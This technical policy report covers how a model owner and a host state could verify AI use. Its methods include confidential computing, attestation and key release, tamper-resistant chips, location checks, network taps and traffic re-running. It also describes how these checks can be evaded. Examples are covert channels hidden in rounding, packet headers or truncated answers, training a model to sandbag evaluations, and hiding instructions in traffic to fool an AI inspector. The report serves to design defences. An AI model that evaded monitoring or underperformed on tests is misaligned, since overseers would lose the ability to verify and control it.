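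The same objection applies to an ordinary online service whose owner keeps the weights in its own building, so it is no reason to reject MPC or homomorphic encryption in particular. It is a stronger objection to model splitting, because B starts with most of the model. B could train only the missing layer until the completed model reproduced A's answers, without needing A's training data. If A splits a model, it should set B's query limit well below the limit for a customer who holds none of the weights.

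## Can hardware enforce conditions on machines that another party holds?

Protected chips let company A run its model in state B's data centre far faster than the cryptographic methods do, and they stop B's staff from reading the weights with ordinary software tools. They do not reliably stop someone who can open a server and attach equipment to it, which B can do in its own building. Engineers have also designed chips that would enforce wider rules, such as where the chips may operate or who must approve a large training run. These designs are years from widespread use, and whoever controlled the rules could use them to put pressure on the chips' owners.

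### From an encrypted file to a running model

A relies on *confidential computing*, which keeps the unencrypted weights in a protected part of the chip that B is not meant to be able to read. Running a language model takes an ordinary processor (CPU) to manage the work and GPUs to do most of the arithmetic, so both need a protected area. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how, with Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, the CPU and the GPU agree on a shared key and encrypt the data that passes between them, so B's technicians can't read the data by tapping the connection.

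A first encrypts the weights and sends them to B, along with the program that will run the model. B stores the encrypted file and starts the program. In Nvidia's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the weights become readable only in the protected memory of the CPU and GPU.

The program requests the key from a key server outside B's control. The server replies with a random number that it will never use again. The chip then produces an *attestation*, a signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. The statement identifies the software by its *measurement*, a hash of the program and its settings, so changing one line of code changes the measurement. The chip includes the random number in the statement to prove that the statement is new. Otherwise B could save a valid attestation, alter the software, and send the old attestation later.

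The server compares the statement with values that A and B agreed in advance. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* says the server should check the CPU, the GPU, the program, the launch settings and the firmware (the basic software built into each device), and withhold the key if anything is missing or different. The server also checks that the chip's maker has not withdrawn its endorsement of that chip.

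If everything matches, the server releases the key, but only to the program that made the request. That program has created a pair of keys and put the public one in its attestation. The server locks its reply with the public key, and only the program holds the private key that opens it. B therefore gains nothing by passing off an honest machine's attestation as coming from a machine it has tampered with, because only the honest machine can open the reply.

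The permission then expires after a set time, and the program must request it again with a fresh attestation. If A refuses, the program should stop answering questions and erase both the key and the readable weights. The effect of a refusal depends on what has already happened.

| When A refuses the key | What B still has |
|---|---|
| Before the first release | An encrypted file it cannot read |
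| While the model is running | Use of the model until the current permission expires |
| After the program has erased the key and the readable weights | The encrypted file and every answer it has already received |
| After someone has copied the readable weights | A working model that A cannot switch off |

A and B have to agree how often to renew the permission. If it lasts an hour, B can misuse the model for at most an hour after A decides to refuse renewal, but any network failure longer than that will cut off the ministries. If it lasts a week, the service will survive most network failures, but B could misuse the model for up to a week.

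B also has a veto because, according to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator can still turn off the power, block the network or refuse to start the program.

### What companies sell

Most commercial services of this kind protect a customer from the company that runs the servers. The AI company Cohere describes its own service in its *Confidential Computing Primer*. An outside attestation service checks the machine, and customers can see the result before sending any data. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced a similar framework in October 2026, in which customers keep their own encryption keys and can demand an attestation before releasing them. A customer that owns a valuable model could use this to protect the model's weights as well as its own data.

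OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, designed its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) specifically for model weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reported WCM's release in September 2026. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer." WCM is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, including "sovereign clouds" inside one country's borders.

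The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, such as the approved software and the type of hardware. Siddique describes the process in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and the organisation that runs the key server both sign the manifest. WCM calls that organisation the "custodian", but this report uses the word for the party that has the machines.

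If B ran the key server and could change its settings, B could approve its own altered software and give itself the key. The server must keep its own record of the manifest that A approved. Otherwise B could write a more permissive manifest, sign it correctly and present it with the request.

Even a server run by A is vulnerable through A's own staff. Nvidia lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that confidential computing does not cover. A could reduce this risk by using Shamir's method to split the server's master key among several administrators.

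The evidence that WCM works is still limited. OPAQUE says it ran the full exchange on an Nvidia H100, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much less demanding because it runs as an ordinary program with invented attestations and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the program released the key to the approved software and refused it to an altered version. The reference software passes all 91 checks in the public test suite, but these also use invented certificates, and Help Net Security points out that they skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. A would need to repeat the tests on B's own machines.

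Siddique also warns that the sample code cannot prove that a real machine has erased a key from its memory when permission lapses. The program needs a reliable clock, because if it took the time from B's server, B could set that server's clock back and the permission would never expire.

Large models are harder to protect because they do not fit on one chip, and the links between chips need protection too. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it would need at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several of them. By October 2026, CoreWeave was planning to protect CPUs, GPUs and the links between them on Nvidia's new Rubin systems, starting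 with selected machines.

### An approved program can still misbehave

An attestation can prove that B's machine is running the agreed program, but not that the program is safe. Siddique observes that if the approved version contains a function for exporting the weights, it will still contain that function after the chip attests to it. A therefore has to review the program for ways B's users could extract the weights.

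B has a similar problem with A. Nvidia says its design does not protect against a malicious program supplied by the model's owner, or against an application that records users' questions. Confidential computing may make such conduct harder to discover, because B's technicians cannot inspect the protected memory while the program runs.

Before the program starts, B's experts or an auditor can read the source code, build the program themselves and confirm that the measurement matches. B can also block every network connection except those the service needs. One of these goes to A's key server, and a program designed to leak data could hide a few bits in the random-looking numbers it sends there, as the missile-silo sensors could have done in their signatures. Fixing the size and frequency of the renewal messages would limit how much could leak this way.

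B also wants to know that A is running the model its experts approved, rather than a cheaper or altered one. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing for AI, starts by committing to the weights. It divides the file into blocks, hashes them, and combines the hashes in stages until one hash represents the whole file. The machine checks each block against these hashes when reading it, which would reveal a change to any part of the file. Android phones have used the same technique since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software.

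### Testing a model that neither side reveals

B may also want to test the model for dangerous abilities before allowing it into the country. If B's experts give A the test questions, A could train the model to pass. Some questions, such as those about weapons, may be secret. But B would need the weights to run the test alone, and A does not want to share them.

In a *mutually private evaluation*, one party encrypts the model weights, the other encrypts the test questions, and each releases its key only to a testing program that both have approved. The program runs the test inside protected hardware and reveals only the result. This resembles the information barrier that nuclear inspectors wanted for warheads, except that it outputs a test score instead of a green or red light.

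The two sides have to limit the number of tests as well as what each one reveals. Suppose the program reports the total score on 500 questions. B could run it again with one question removed, and the change in the score would show whether the model had answered that question correctly. By repeating this for each question, B could learn all 500 results. The two sides could prevent this by fixing the set of questions in advance with a commitment and allowing only one run.

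OpenMined has tried the procedure with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a small public model and public questions in place of secret ones. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, inside protected hardware. The results are encouraging for the software, but no participant had a strong reason to break into the machine.

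Petrie and colleagues suggest building such tests into the rules for training. A chip could test the model at intervals and stop the training if the score passed an agreed limit. They see a serious weakness in this approach, because a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Checking that this hadn't happened would be very difficult without exposing the developer's methods.

### The custodian can open the server

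In 2025 researchers published the WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks on protected chips. All three required an attacker with physical access to attach equipment inside the server. WireTap and Battering RAM affected machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked on newer Intel and AMD systems. SecurityWeek reports that it also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which depends on the CPU's protection.

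These attacks can expose the contents of protected memory, including, on some chips, the key that signs attestations. An attacker with this key can forge an attestation that an unprotected machine is protected. A's key server would accept the signature and send the decryption key to a machine that B could read. Help Net Security describes this as a sharp limit of WCM, because a signature made by the chip looks the same as one made by an attacker with the key.

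The chip makers do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) calls them out of scope, and AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025). At the time, there was no evidence that anyone had used the TEE.fail attack outside the laboratory. Software changes might reduce the risk but would probably be expensive.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces the weakness to the way current chips encrypt their memory. A full repair would require changing the hardware, which Sakurai considers unrealistic to wait for. Intel once made a version for personal computers that resisted this kind of attack, but discontinued it partly because it was slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that makers across the industry made the same choice, giving up resistance to physical attack to keep the loss of speed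 very small. Customers therefore also have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines.

The defenders' main reply is that well-guarded data centres already keep attackers away from the servers. The remaining risk is that a thief will pass off a server kept elsewhere as part of such a data centre. To prevent this, Sakurai proposes that the data centre's operator sign a certificate for each processor, using the processor's unique identity number. The key server would check this certificate along with the attestation. In tests, this check added about five milliseconds. The operator could also cancel a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own processors.

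This helps A if a cloud company that A trusts runs the data centre on B's territory, but not if B's ministry runs it, because the certificate would then only confirm that the machine belonged to the party A was worried about. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines.

In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne, a compute policy researcher, proposes extending the checks to the whole building. Aarne would combine the chips' attestations with tamper-evident security cameras that outsiders can view and entry controls they can verify. Many of the parts exist, but there are no common standards for putting them together. If A's staff saw someone open a server, they could refuse the next renewal. The cameras would help less against a breakout, because the key and the readable weights would already be in the machines'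 memory.

### Who vouches for the chip?

A and B must also trust the chip's maker. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the chip's signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it. This lets the maker confirm that an attestation comes from a genuine chip, but a dishonest maker could also vouch for a false one. A government with authority over the maker might order it to do so, or to put a hidden function in an update.

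If A and the maker are both American and B is not, B has much more to fear from a secret order than A does. The checking service may not be fully independent either. For example, Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority to examine attestations. The service is independent of Cohere but belongs to Intel, which makes processors.

A commercial customer may reasonably accept this, because a maker that betrayed one customer would risk losing the others. A rival government has less reason to accept it. An AI chip is also far more complicated than the instruments that nuclear inspectors distrusted.

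### Chips with their own rulebook

The *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or *flexHEG*, is designed for states that do not trust each other's chip makers. Petrie and colleagues set it out in a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a second, simpler processor that controls everything going in and out. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that each state's engineers could examine it, and the states would also monitor how it was made.

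The guarantee processor could sign statements about the chip's work, or stop any work that broke the rules. If 10,000 chips trained a model together, their guarantee processors could add up the computation and confirm that the total was below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact figure. They could also encrypt A's weights whenever the weights left a chip, so that only other approved chips could read them.

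The enclosure would detect attempts to open it and then erase the chip's secrets, including the key used to sign the chip's statements. It could also blow thousands of tiny fuses to destroy the chip. The designers want this mechanism to be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what it protects. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that claims about past work only need an enclosure that shows inspectors signs of tampering afterward, because a covert adversary would not risk leaving them. A promise about future work has to hold even against a state that no longer cares about being caught, so the enclosure must disable the chip before the attacker gains control of it.

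The number of chips that B must open matters too. Suppose B's technicians have a 90% chance of opening an enclosure without leaving a trace. Their chance of opening 100 without leaving a trace is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9^100). An imperfect enclosure can therefore help enforce a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It is much less reliable for protecting weights, since opening one chip may be enough to steal them.

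*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a similar standard, based on a comparison between AI chips and nuclear safeguards. It argues that governments should aim for enclosures that reveal tampering, as the IAEA's methods do, rather than enclosures that nobody can open.

### Who may sign an update?

The guarantee processor would need updates to repair security flaws and change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update regularly, for example every three months. If the owner did not install it, the chip would stop working. Whoever controlled the updates would therefore have a good deal of control over the chips.

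| Who must approve an update | The main danger |
|---|---|
| The chip's owner | The owner can remove the rules |
| The maker | The maker's government can change the rules or withhold the update |
| Both A and B | Either can block an urgent repair, and the chips stop at the deadline |
| Any three of five states | Three states can impose rules on the other two |

Petrie and Aarne would allow different approval requirements for different kinds of update. A and B might let an independent laboratory approve security repairs, but require both their signatures for a new rule. An update could also change who approves later updates, so the parties would need to protect the approval rules most carefully. Otherwise, three states out of five could vote to let two of them approve all later updates.

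A deadline is also dangerous when two parties can each veto updates. If B refused to sign any update until A lowered its prices, both would face the same chips stopping at the deadline. They could avoid this by letting the chips keep running under the last approved rules during a dispute, but a known security flaw might then go unfixed for months.

### How soon could such chips exist?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chipmaker would need one to four years to build a flexHEG into its leading chips. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the chipmaker starts. If it started in January 2027, chips without a flexHEG would remain useful for that work until between late 2030 and late 2034.

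Adding parts to existing chips would be faster. For instance, a network card already handles data passing between machines, so engineers could replace it with one that also checks the rules. But an attacker could more easily separate an added part from the chip. New firmware would be faster still, but it would need the cooperation of the companies that make the chips' components, and a physical attack can defeat the checks that block unauthorised firmware.

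*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of these ideas in April 2026. Its "near-term" rating means a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term |
| Location checks built into tamper-resistant hardware | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG statements about a chip's work | Needs research and development |
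| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Training that starts only after several parties sign | Speculative |

The paper found the same pattern across all 20 mechanisms it studied, and those most needed for treaties were among the least mature. This is consistent with *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which treats protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an unsolved problem. That paper reports on an August 2024 workshop of security, AI and policy researchers.

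### Location checks

Location checks are the most advanced of these proposals, partly because smuggling has created demand for them. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to US Justice Department figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

The method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical cables travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so in practice the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. Passing the message through another machine only adds delay, which makes the chip appear further away.

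*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough to check the chips' locations, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. But if a smuggler extracted a chip's signing key, a computer in the permitted country could use the key to answer in the chip's place. The check would also miss remote use of the chips, as would counting them.

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would have required export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would also have had to report chips that had moved or gone to another user without permission. Only software could realistically have met that deadline, since hardware changes take years. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their own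 chips, including their location.

### When a licence expires

An expiring licence gives the issuer more control than a location check, because the issuer can stop the chip by refusing to renew the licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one version in which an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which is a similar idea, although those customers aren't assumed to be hostile.

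Another version spreads thousands of small locks across the chip's surface, each controlling a circuit the chip needs. Each lock would use at most about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand locks would use up to about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many locks instead of one, but the locks would have no single barrier around them.

Licences give A's government a stronger penalty than withholding future chips, because it could also stop the chips B has already bought. B may therefore prefer slower chips without a lock.

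### Could the lock become a weapon?

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained a kill switch or a backdoor, and argued against adding either because hackers might learn to use it.

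The regulator published no technical evidence, so the episode only weakly supports the claim that the H20 had a hidden switch. But the broader fear is reasonable even if no existing chip has one. If a government can shut off a rival's chips over a breach of the AI agreement, it can threaten to do the same in a dispute about tariffs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this political objection as more serious than the technical difficulties of remote shut-off. It notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several countries could share control of the shut-off.

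In defence of these mechanisms, O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location reports might persuade the United States to sell chips to countries it would otherwise exclude. B would then accept a check in exchange for chips it could not buy before. This argument is more persuasive for location reports than for licences, because B's chips will keep running if it refuses a location request, unless someone has linked the report to an off-switch.

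Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states control the rules, so that no single government could stop the chips. They also discuss kinds of work that no later rule could forbid. In one of their examples, a leading AI developer installs its model on flexHEG chips in another state and gives that state private use of it that the developer cannot revoke. The state cannot copy the model or remove its safeguards.

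An irrevocable right would protect B from a sudden shut-off but would also take away A's best penalty. If B then used the model for forbidden surveillance, A could refuse to send newer versions but could not stop the old one, unless the chip could detect the forbidden use.

A and B could apply different terms to different versions. B's hospitals might have an irrevocable right to use an older model, while the newest model requires a new key every day. They could also agree that A must give 90 days' notice before refusing to renew the key in a commercial dispute, but may refuse immediately if someone opens a server.

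## How can an outsider check what a data centre is doing?

An outsider who doesn't trust the chips' own reports can instead check the data that enters and leaves the machines. In a 2026 design by Cankaya, the outsider receives hashes of all this traffic and can later demand that a random sample be re-run in a sealed room inside the data centre. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Some of the parts are on sale, but others are only designs, and nobody has built the whole system. The system also couldn't detect a data centre that its owner never declared.

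### One request, from question to verdict

Cankaya considers rival states that have agreed, for example, to run only approved models and not to use them for covert influence campaigns. The custodian owns the machines and the model. Its chips are arranged in groups of perhaps a few hundred, and data can enter or leave a group only through cables that the verifier monitors.

Suppose an official in the custodian's government asks the model to translate a letter. The request travels through a fibre-optic cable, where a *network tap* copies it. The copying needs only a splitter, which is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light passes from one into the other. The tap can't detect where the letter begins or ends, because the same cable carries other users' questions, file transfers and engineers' commands, so it cuts the stream into blocks and hashes each one.

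The tap sends only hashes to the verifier. A second splitter gives the custodian a copy of everything the tap sends out. The custodian hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the results with this copy to confirm that nothing else left the building. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because the last digits of a very precise timestamp could hide a message. Each side records for itself when each hash arrives.

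The custodian stores the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. The hashes commit the custodian to the original traffic, so it can't later substitute a more innocent version.

Weeks later, the verifier issues a *challenge*, which is a demand to check some hashes picked at random. One of them covers the translation. The challenge enters the sealed room through a one-way link, and the custodian has to supply the original traffic, the model and a record of how the chips ran it. Each side has its own computer in the room. The computers hash the traffic to confirm that it matches the chosen hashes, rerun the model on the letter to see whether it produces the same translation, and check the work against the agreed rules. If both computers produce the same verdict, it leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, the verdict may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked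 about.

If the custodian can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the translation comes out differently, the custodian may have lied about the work, or a machine may have made an error, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if their computers disagree, in which case no verdict leaves the room. A computer could be rigged to disagree, because the missing verdict would give the verifier one bit of information. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance how many such failures to tolerate.

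### Doing without a trusted chip

Nuclear inspectors ran into a problem because each side wanted to be the last to examine the instrument. Cankaya thinks AI researchers should largely stop trying to build a complex chip that rival states would both trust. Saboteurs can hide a function in a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding any parts, and even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal it.

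In this design, both sides have to inspect only the parts that do no computing, such as splitters, one-way links and enclosures. An inspector can check a splitter under a microscope. For everything else, each side relies on its own equipment and watches what the other's equipment sends.

The verifier's tap could still send a secret message by varying the brightness or timing of its light. To prevent this, the custodian converts the signal to electricity and resends it as new light, at times the custodian chooses. But this would let the custodian alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the tap, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

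The sealed room needs at least three computers, one trusted by the custodian, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different suppliers, hardware and software, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. A computer simple enough for its owner to trust fully is too slow to run a large model, so it passes that work to ordinary, untrusted AI chips. The chips receive the question but not the answer that the custodian claims the model gave, so a sabotaged chip can't copy that answer to fake a match.

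The hashes could reveal secrets if each one covered too little text. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash every possibility in advance and look up each token of the answer. They estimate that one specialised chip could work out meaningful passages of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing a hundred packets together would solve the problem.

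A further difficulty for company A and state B is that the model belongs to A, not to the custodian. To re-run the work, B's computer in the sealed room would need readable weights, which A doesn't want B to have. The room would therefore have to be sealed against both sides, even though it is in B's building. B could instead leave the re-running to A's computer and the third party's, but it would then have to trust them if they accused it of a breach.

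### What must be true of the building

The hashes are only useful if no data bypasses the taps. Cankaya therefore treats physical security as a precondition.

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The monitored machines have no other connection to the outside | Secret work could travel over an extra cable |
| Sensors watch for suspicious radio signals and sound, and filters block signals on the power lines | The machines could transmit results through the walls or the electricity supply |
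| Guards or cameras record who enters and which devices they touch | Someone could carry out a disk or replace a tap |
| Someone watches the taps' cables and the outer perimeter at all times | The custodian could reroute a cable around a tap |
| Both sides inspect random samples of the optical parts and sensors | A part could contain a hidden circuit |
| Each side makes its own trusted computers, or has them made at home | The other side could plant a hidden function |

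The verifier's radio and sound sensors may send it only an alarm, since their readings could reveal secrets too.

Blocking every hidden signal from a large data centre is probably impossible, so Cankaya aims to keep such signals below a few kilobits a second, which is too slow to carry much useful work. The sealed room needs stricter protection because the verifier's own programmable computer handles the custodian's weights and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may be as small as three racks of servers, which makes it easier to guard. Cankaya has not settled how to install the two sides' equipment securely or how to power it.

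### What do the taps cost?

Taps at the edge of the data centre are cheap because little data enters or leaves. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the materials would cost $885,000 for a site with 200,000 chips, even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

Taps inside the building reveal more but cost more.

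| Where the tap is | What it can record | Estimated share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the edge | Questions, answers and engineers' commands | About 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Which weights and training data the chips load or save | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between groups of chips | Samples of the calculations that chips share | 0.2–1.5% |

The links between chips carry so much data that taps there could record only random samples. Chips in the same rack often communicate over copper wires, whose signals a glass splitter can't copy. Tapping those wires would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects this to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips in a single group, so taps placed between groups could miss an entire training run for an advanced model.

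The custodian also has to store the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate this for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. A common format for sending answers uses about 200 bytes per token, so the site would produce 40 gigabytes a second, or 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Sending several tokens in each packet would reduce the amount of data considerably. None of these estimates includes the guards, the shielding or the sealed room.

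### Hiding results in ordinary traffic

The custodian may be able to run a forbidden job unnoticed, but to get the results out of its own machines, it has to send them past the taps, which record everything. It could hide the results in ordinary traffic.

Packets of data have headers, like the address on an envelope, and some of the numbers in them are random. The custodian could replace these random numbers with pieces of a secret file. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that overwrites them with new random numbers. Each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The result is random if either side chose at random, so neither can use it to send a message. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in their timing.

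The custodian could still leak information by cutting an answer short and blaming a hardware fault. The choice of where to stop an 8,000-token answer can carry about 13 bits. A site with 200,000 chips might have 96 genuine faults a day, so a custodian that kept to the normal rate could smuggle out about 1,250 bits a day. That is enough for a short text message but far too little to steal a model.

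### Answers that change when the work is repeated

A much larger leak comes from rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they still round, and the order in which they add numbers depends partly on how many requests they process together. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model outputs.

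If the verifier accepts such differences as innocent, the custodian can choose between the two words itself and encode data in its choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1,000-gigabyte model in less than three days. That rate would be tens of thousands of times the few kilobits a second that Cankaya wants to allow through the walls. This is a worst case, which assumes that the data centre works at full capacity and the custodian controls every answer.

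The remedy is to make the re-run exact, which requires the custodian to record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips were processing together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. Cankaya has used such records to reproduce the rounding of a model with 4 billion weights, in a simulation that was not built for speed. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives the same result every time, apparently with little loss of speed.

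An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that simulating an AI chip on a different machine takes around 10,000 times as much computation as using the chip itself. Random sampling reduces the total burden, because a verifier that re-ran one request in a million would add only about 1% to the site's computing load. But work that originally took ten seconds might take more than a day to repeat. The untrusted AI chips in the sealed room could repeat the work much faster if they were the same type as the custodian's.

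Cankaya's alternative to the sealed room is the *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that lets the verifier confirm an answer came from the declared model without revealing the weights. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If proving time keeps growing with model size as it has in tests, a model 100 times larger would need 1,000 chips to prove as many requests. These proofs don't yet reproduce the chips' rounding, and in the usual systems the custodian has to disclose the model's structure.

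### Telling training from inference

Some agreements may forbid only the training of new models, and a verifier can check this without reading the traffic. A developer usually trains a large model as many copies, each on its own group of chips. After every step, the copies have to exchange corrections to their weights. During inference, the copies answer separate questions and have nothing to exchange. A limit on the data that passes between groups, called an *interconnect limit*, can therefore block most large training runs while the model continues to answer questions.

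*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data must be moved to train DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, and to answer questions with it. One set of corrections to the weights is about 1,300 gigabytes, and a training step might take ten seconds, so each copy of the model would have to send and receive on the order of 100 gigabytes a second. Answering questions takes about a megabyte a second for a group of 72 chips.

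They tested the idea on two machines with two A100 chips each. Training sent 2–3 gigabytes a second between the machines. Text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second. They proposed a limit of one megabyte a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded that limit, so a real agreement would need an exception for loading.

They also tried to evade detection using DiLoCo, a method for training over slow connections. Each machine trained alone for 500 steps before the two exchanged corrections. This reduced the total traffic from more than 10,000 gigabytes to about 100, but the exchanges still produced bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second, which were easy to see.

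A hard limit on transfer speed would do more than an alarm, especially against large models. At one megabyte a second, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about 15 days. For the model in the experiment, which had 8 billion weights, it would take four to five hours. A patient custodian might accept that delay, and could shorten it by compressing the corrections.

The experiment is weak evidence about a real data centre. It used four chips, and the monitoring software ran on the custodian's own machines, where the custodian could easily falsify the readings. The software took readings only every 15 seconds, so the alarm for fast traffic could miss short bursts, although a second alarm tracked the hourly total. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test methods that adjust only a small share of the weights, or reinforcement learning, which involves far more inference than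 ordinary training because the model learns from answers it has generated. Both could be harder to tell from permitted work. In addition, no limit on traffic between groups can stop training that fits inside one group.

### Questioning a machine's memory

The verifier can also check what a machine is storing. In a *memory challenge*, a device requests the data at a random position in the machine's memory and times the reply. A server can read its own working memory in 0.07–0.2 microseconds. Fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds, and reading it from a fast disk takes at least three. A slow reply therefore suggests the data isn't where the custodian said it was.

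The same method can confirm that a machine has no room for a hidden model. The verifier fills the memory with random data, which the custodian can't compress, and asks for pieces of it. If every reply is correct and on time, the random data must have replaced whatever was there before. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of chips, and hours for its disks. The machines couldn't serve customers during the check.

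The timing device has to be close to the memory, because network delays could hide a one-microsecond difference. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used timing over a network to distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### Judging what a permitted model is for

An outsider can easily check whether a model is on an approved list. The hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. For example, translating a letter may be an ordinary government task or part of a surveillance operation, and someone has to read the text to judge which.

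Human inspectors could check a data centre, but they would remember the secrets they read. Baker and colleagues suggest AI inspectors, which could investigate as flexibly as people and have their memories wiped afterwards. In Cankaya's design, the inspector would run inside the sealed room and could report only in an agreed format. A proposed method called Agentic Witnessing limits each answer to "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer would therefore reveal at most two bits, and 100 questions at most 200 bits.

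Hausenloy and Li have built a simple AI inspector using Claude, Anthropic's model. It read measurements such as power use, memory use and temperature to infer whether the chips were training a model or answering questions, and how large the model was. Inferring the purpose of the work is harder. Anthropic's own system, Clio, looks for patterns in how customers use Claude and has caught coordinated misuse. Anthropic deliberately doesn't let Clio trigger penalties automatically.

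The custodian could try to deceive an AI inspector by hiding instructions in the traffic, such as an order to report that all is well. It could also split a surveillance job into thousands of requests that each look harmless, so a random sample would never show the whole job. The inspector would then need to see related requests together, which would expose more of the custodian's secrets to the verifier's computer.

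If three computers all run the same inspector on the same records, their agreement confirms that the program ran correctly, but not that the inspector judged the evidence correctly. Storing the traffic gives the verifier some protection, because a better inspector can examine it years later, and a custodian that wants to cheat has to deceive that inspector too.

### What has anyone built?

Ordinary network taps have been on sale for years. The German stock exchange in Frankfurt uses 60 devices to copy, time and store its trading traffic. But the exchange controls these devices, so they don't have to satisfy two sides that distrust each other. Two engineering groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype taps for AI chips. Amodo has also built a device that limits traffic between trays of chips.

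| Part | Furthest stage so far |
|---|---|
| Taps for AI chips | Physical prototypes, 2025 and 2026 |
| Gateway that cleans traffic | A working device with one trusted owner; the version for two rivals exists only as a software simulation |
| Interconnect limits | Software tested on four chips; a hardware prototype |
| Exact re-running | Demonstrated on a model with 4 billion weights |
| Memory challenges | Early tests of memory wiping by Amodo |
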